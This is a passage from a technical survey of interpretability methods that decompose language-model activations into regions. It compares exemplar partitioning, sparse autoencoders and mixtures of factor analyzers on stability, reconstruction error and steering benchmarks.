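Because the first activation in a region becomes its exemplar, the dictionary depends on the order of the text. For each of three thresholds, Rumbelow built five dictionaries from the same data in different orders, then matched the regions of each pair of dictionaries by the cosine between the regions' averages. The mean cosine was between 0.70 and 0.73. It was about 0.8 for the most stable fifth of regions, as ranked by the measure below, and about 0.6 for the least stable fifth. These figures leave out regions without a match, which makes the dictionaries look slightly more alike.

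One can predict which regions are stable from a single dictionary. Rumbelow's measure is

D = log₁₀(m · c²),

where m is the number of members and c measures how closely they agree in direction. Its rank correlation with stability is about 0.68. Large regions with similar members have reliable averages, while an average of a few members, or of very different ones, changes more from run to run. How close an exemplar lies to its region's average does not help: regions where it lies closer were slightly less stable.

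Rumbelow compares averages because they are less sensitive to order than exemplars. Comparing averages is a reasonable way to test whether the regions correspond to something in the data, but it does not show that the labels are stable, because two runs can produce almost the same region and attach different texts to it.

SAEs trained from different seeds also disagree, and SAE dictionaries overlap only partly with those from Exemplar Partitioning. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest on each region's direction with the 100 that scored highest on each SAE atom. With 203 regions, about one region in five shared more than half of its top tokens with an SAE atom, but only 0.3 per cent of SAE atoms had such a match among the regions. With 20,295 regions, that share rose to 6.7 per cent.

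In this comparison, averages beat exemplars by more in the fine dictionary, where 10.9 per cent of regions had a strong match with averages and 7.3 per cent with exemplars. With 203 regions, the figures were 19.7 and 18.2 per cent. AxBench showed the opposite pattern, so smaller regions do not always make exemplars as good as averages.

### Heavy features hide light ones

Rumbelow acknowledges a more basic limitation. If an activation is a weighted sum of features, two activations are close when they share the features with the largest weights. Regions therefore form around those features first, and features with smaller weights only divide the regions further.

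Rumbelow's example is a word for a colour, whose activation might have a large component for the colour, a smaller one for the language of the sentence and the smallest for the word's grammatical role. Suppose these components are perpendicular and account for 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the squared length. Without centring, two words for red in different languages and roles have a cosine of 0.8, so they are 0.2 apart. Two French words for different colours are at least 0.8 apart, even if they have the same role.

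A threshold of 0.3 then gives one region per colour. A threshold of 0.1 divides each colour's region by language, and 0.02 divides it by grammatical role as well. No threshold puts all the French words in one region and all the English words in another. With 10 colours, 2 languages and 5 roles, the finest dictionary has 100 regions, whereas a dictionary with one atom per feature would need only 17 atoms.

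An experiment with Gemma-2-2B shows the same pattern. Rumbelow used prompts with a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and recorded the last token's activation. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it never had its own region, but it did divide the regions for red and blue.

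Some information about the colour in brackets survives. With three regions, the second-nearest region was always the one for that colour. Rumbelow also suggests subtracting neighbouring exemplars and interpreting the remainder. In the three-column example, (2, 1) minus (2, 0) leaves the pure feature (0, 1). Matching pursuit uses this kind of subtraction to find its next atom, so the proposal restores part of the additive model that the partition dropped.

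Clustering by averages has the same limitation. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a forum post, applied repeated k-means to Qwen2.5-7B. The 2,048 clusters included separate ones for the word "in" after a verb, in medical contexts and at the start of a sentence. These clusters divide uses of the same word by context instead of grouping different words that share a context.

The clusters are nevertheless easy to recognise. In the post's test, a language model had to tell 20 examples from one cluster apart from 20 examples drawn from different clusters. It succeeded about 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for SAE features. The post notes that this comparison may be unfair. At the coarsest level, the 20 best examples were chosen from about 161,000 per cluster, but from only about 39 per SAE feature. A cluster can also be coherent without isolating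 a concept. For example, a region might contain only French words for red.

Tyagi raised this problem with a different example. One region might combine happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another might combine it with delicious food. Both would separate happy texts from sad ones, but neither would contain happiness on its own.

Rumbelow replied that the model might have two representations of happiness, in which case demanding a single region would impose a human idea of the concept on the model. Rumbelow also recommended testing regions by intervening on the model, and described the existing intervention experiments as inconclusive.

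Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but the argument about colours does not depend on human categories. If an activation contains a separate, smaller component, distance between whole activations will usually fail to isolate it, whatever it means. Tyagi similarly answered that sparsity only requires few features to be active on each input, and that the features themselves may be complex.

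Tyagi also suggested using a larger distance threshold for creating exemplars than for assigning activations to regions. If exemplars are more than 2φ apart, no activation can be within φ of two of them. Some activations would then have no exemplar within φ, which weakens the coverage guarantee. The change would make membership clearer, but regions would still form around the heaviest features.

### Regions with directions of their own

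A single representative ignores everything that varies within its region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep part of this variation with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. Each region k generates activations of the form

a = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ is a matrix with ten columns, z holds ten random coefficients and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. Training adjusts the centres, the matrices, the noise and the frequency of each region to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The model then describes an activation mainly by the centre of its most probable region plus a combination of that region's ten directions.

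The method is thus a low-rank approximation within each region. As with other low-rank approximations, rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the model unchanged, so only the subspace they span is well defined.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. Within the "National" region, different directions promoted words about historic registers, sports leagues and political bodies. A lighter feature can therefore appear as a direction within a region instead of splitting it. But each region has its own directions, and the mixture does not link the direction for French in a region of words for red to the direction for French in a region of words for blue.

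Concepts also span several regions. Shafran and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the regions they examined had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent had the same theme as all three.

The additional directions improve reconstruction considerably. The table shows the mean squared error of the largest mixtures, k-means with the same number of clusters, and published SAEs.

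| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues' figures show lower error for the mixture than for the SAE in two of the four settings, although they write that SAEs have lower error in all four. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means has lower error than the SAE.

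They also estimated how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting every part by its length, and got 0.96 for mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs. The two figures come from different procedures. A mixture has only two parts to judge, the centre and the position within the region, and students judged the position by comparing examples. For SAEs, a language model checked whether the published description of each active atom fitted the context.

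Another test measured how well each method locates the part of an activation that carries specific information, such as a city's continent or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The mixtures outperformed SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. However, the mixtures had an advantage because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's training examples.

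Variants of the mixture show when one representative per region is enough. On Gemma, using only the centres hardly changed the results for cities' continents, countries and languages, but it reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice task from 80 to 39 per cent. A model with a single region and its own directions also matched the mixture on the facts about cities, but reached 35 per cent on the multiple-choice task. High accuracy on that task therefore required both several regions and directions within them.

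Shafran and colleagues steered a model's output by moving an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. They used a score that combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still. When they added a multiple of the centre to the activation instead of moving towards the centre, the mean score fell from 0.24 to 0.12, which suggests that a centre is more useful as a point to move towards than as a direction to add.

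Averages were also better starting points for training. When Shafran and colleagues initialised the centres with randomly chosen recorded activations instead of k-means averages, training converged slightly faster but ended with a worse fit to the data.

*Through the LENS* (2026) reports that such mixtures also beat an SAE and a simple difference of averages at steering a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5. In *MAxBench*, a broader test with more mixed results, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with many possible values, such as animals or days of the week. They sampled points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards them, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. To score high, the text had to be fluent, follow the instructions and mention the concept in varied forms.

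On Gemma-3-1B, mixtures scored 1.40 and SAEs 0.99. Simple methods that fit one centre and a few directions to examples of the concept scored 1.54 to 1.59. Mixtures were also unreliable. For days of the week, they scored 1.55 on Qwen-3.5-4B but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs scored 1.40.

Appapogu and colleagues also tested points scattered in random directions around the average activation for the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, these scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixtures, even though they used no learned directions. On the other three models, the random points did substantially worse, so both the directions and the centre mattered there.
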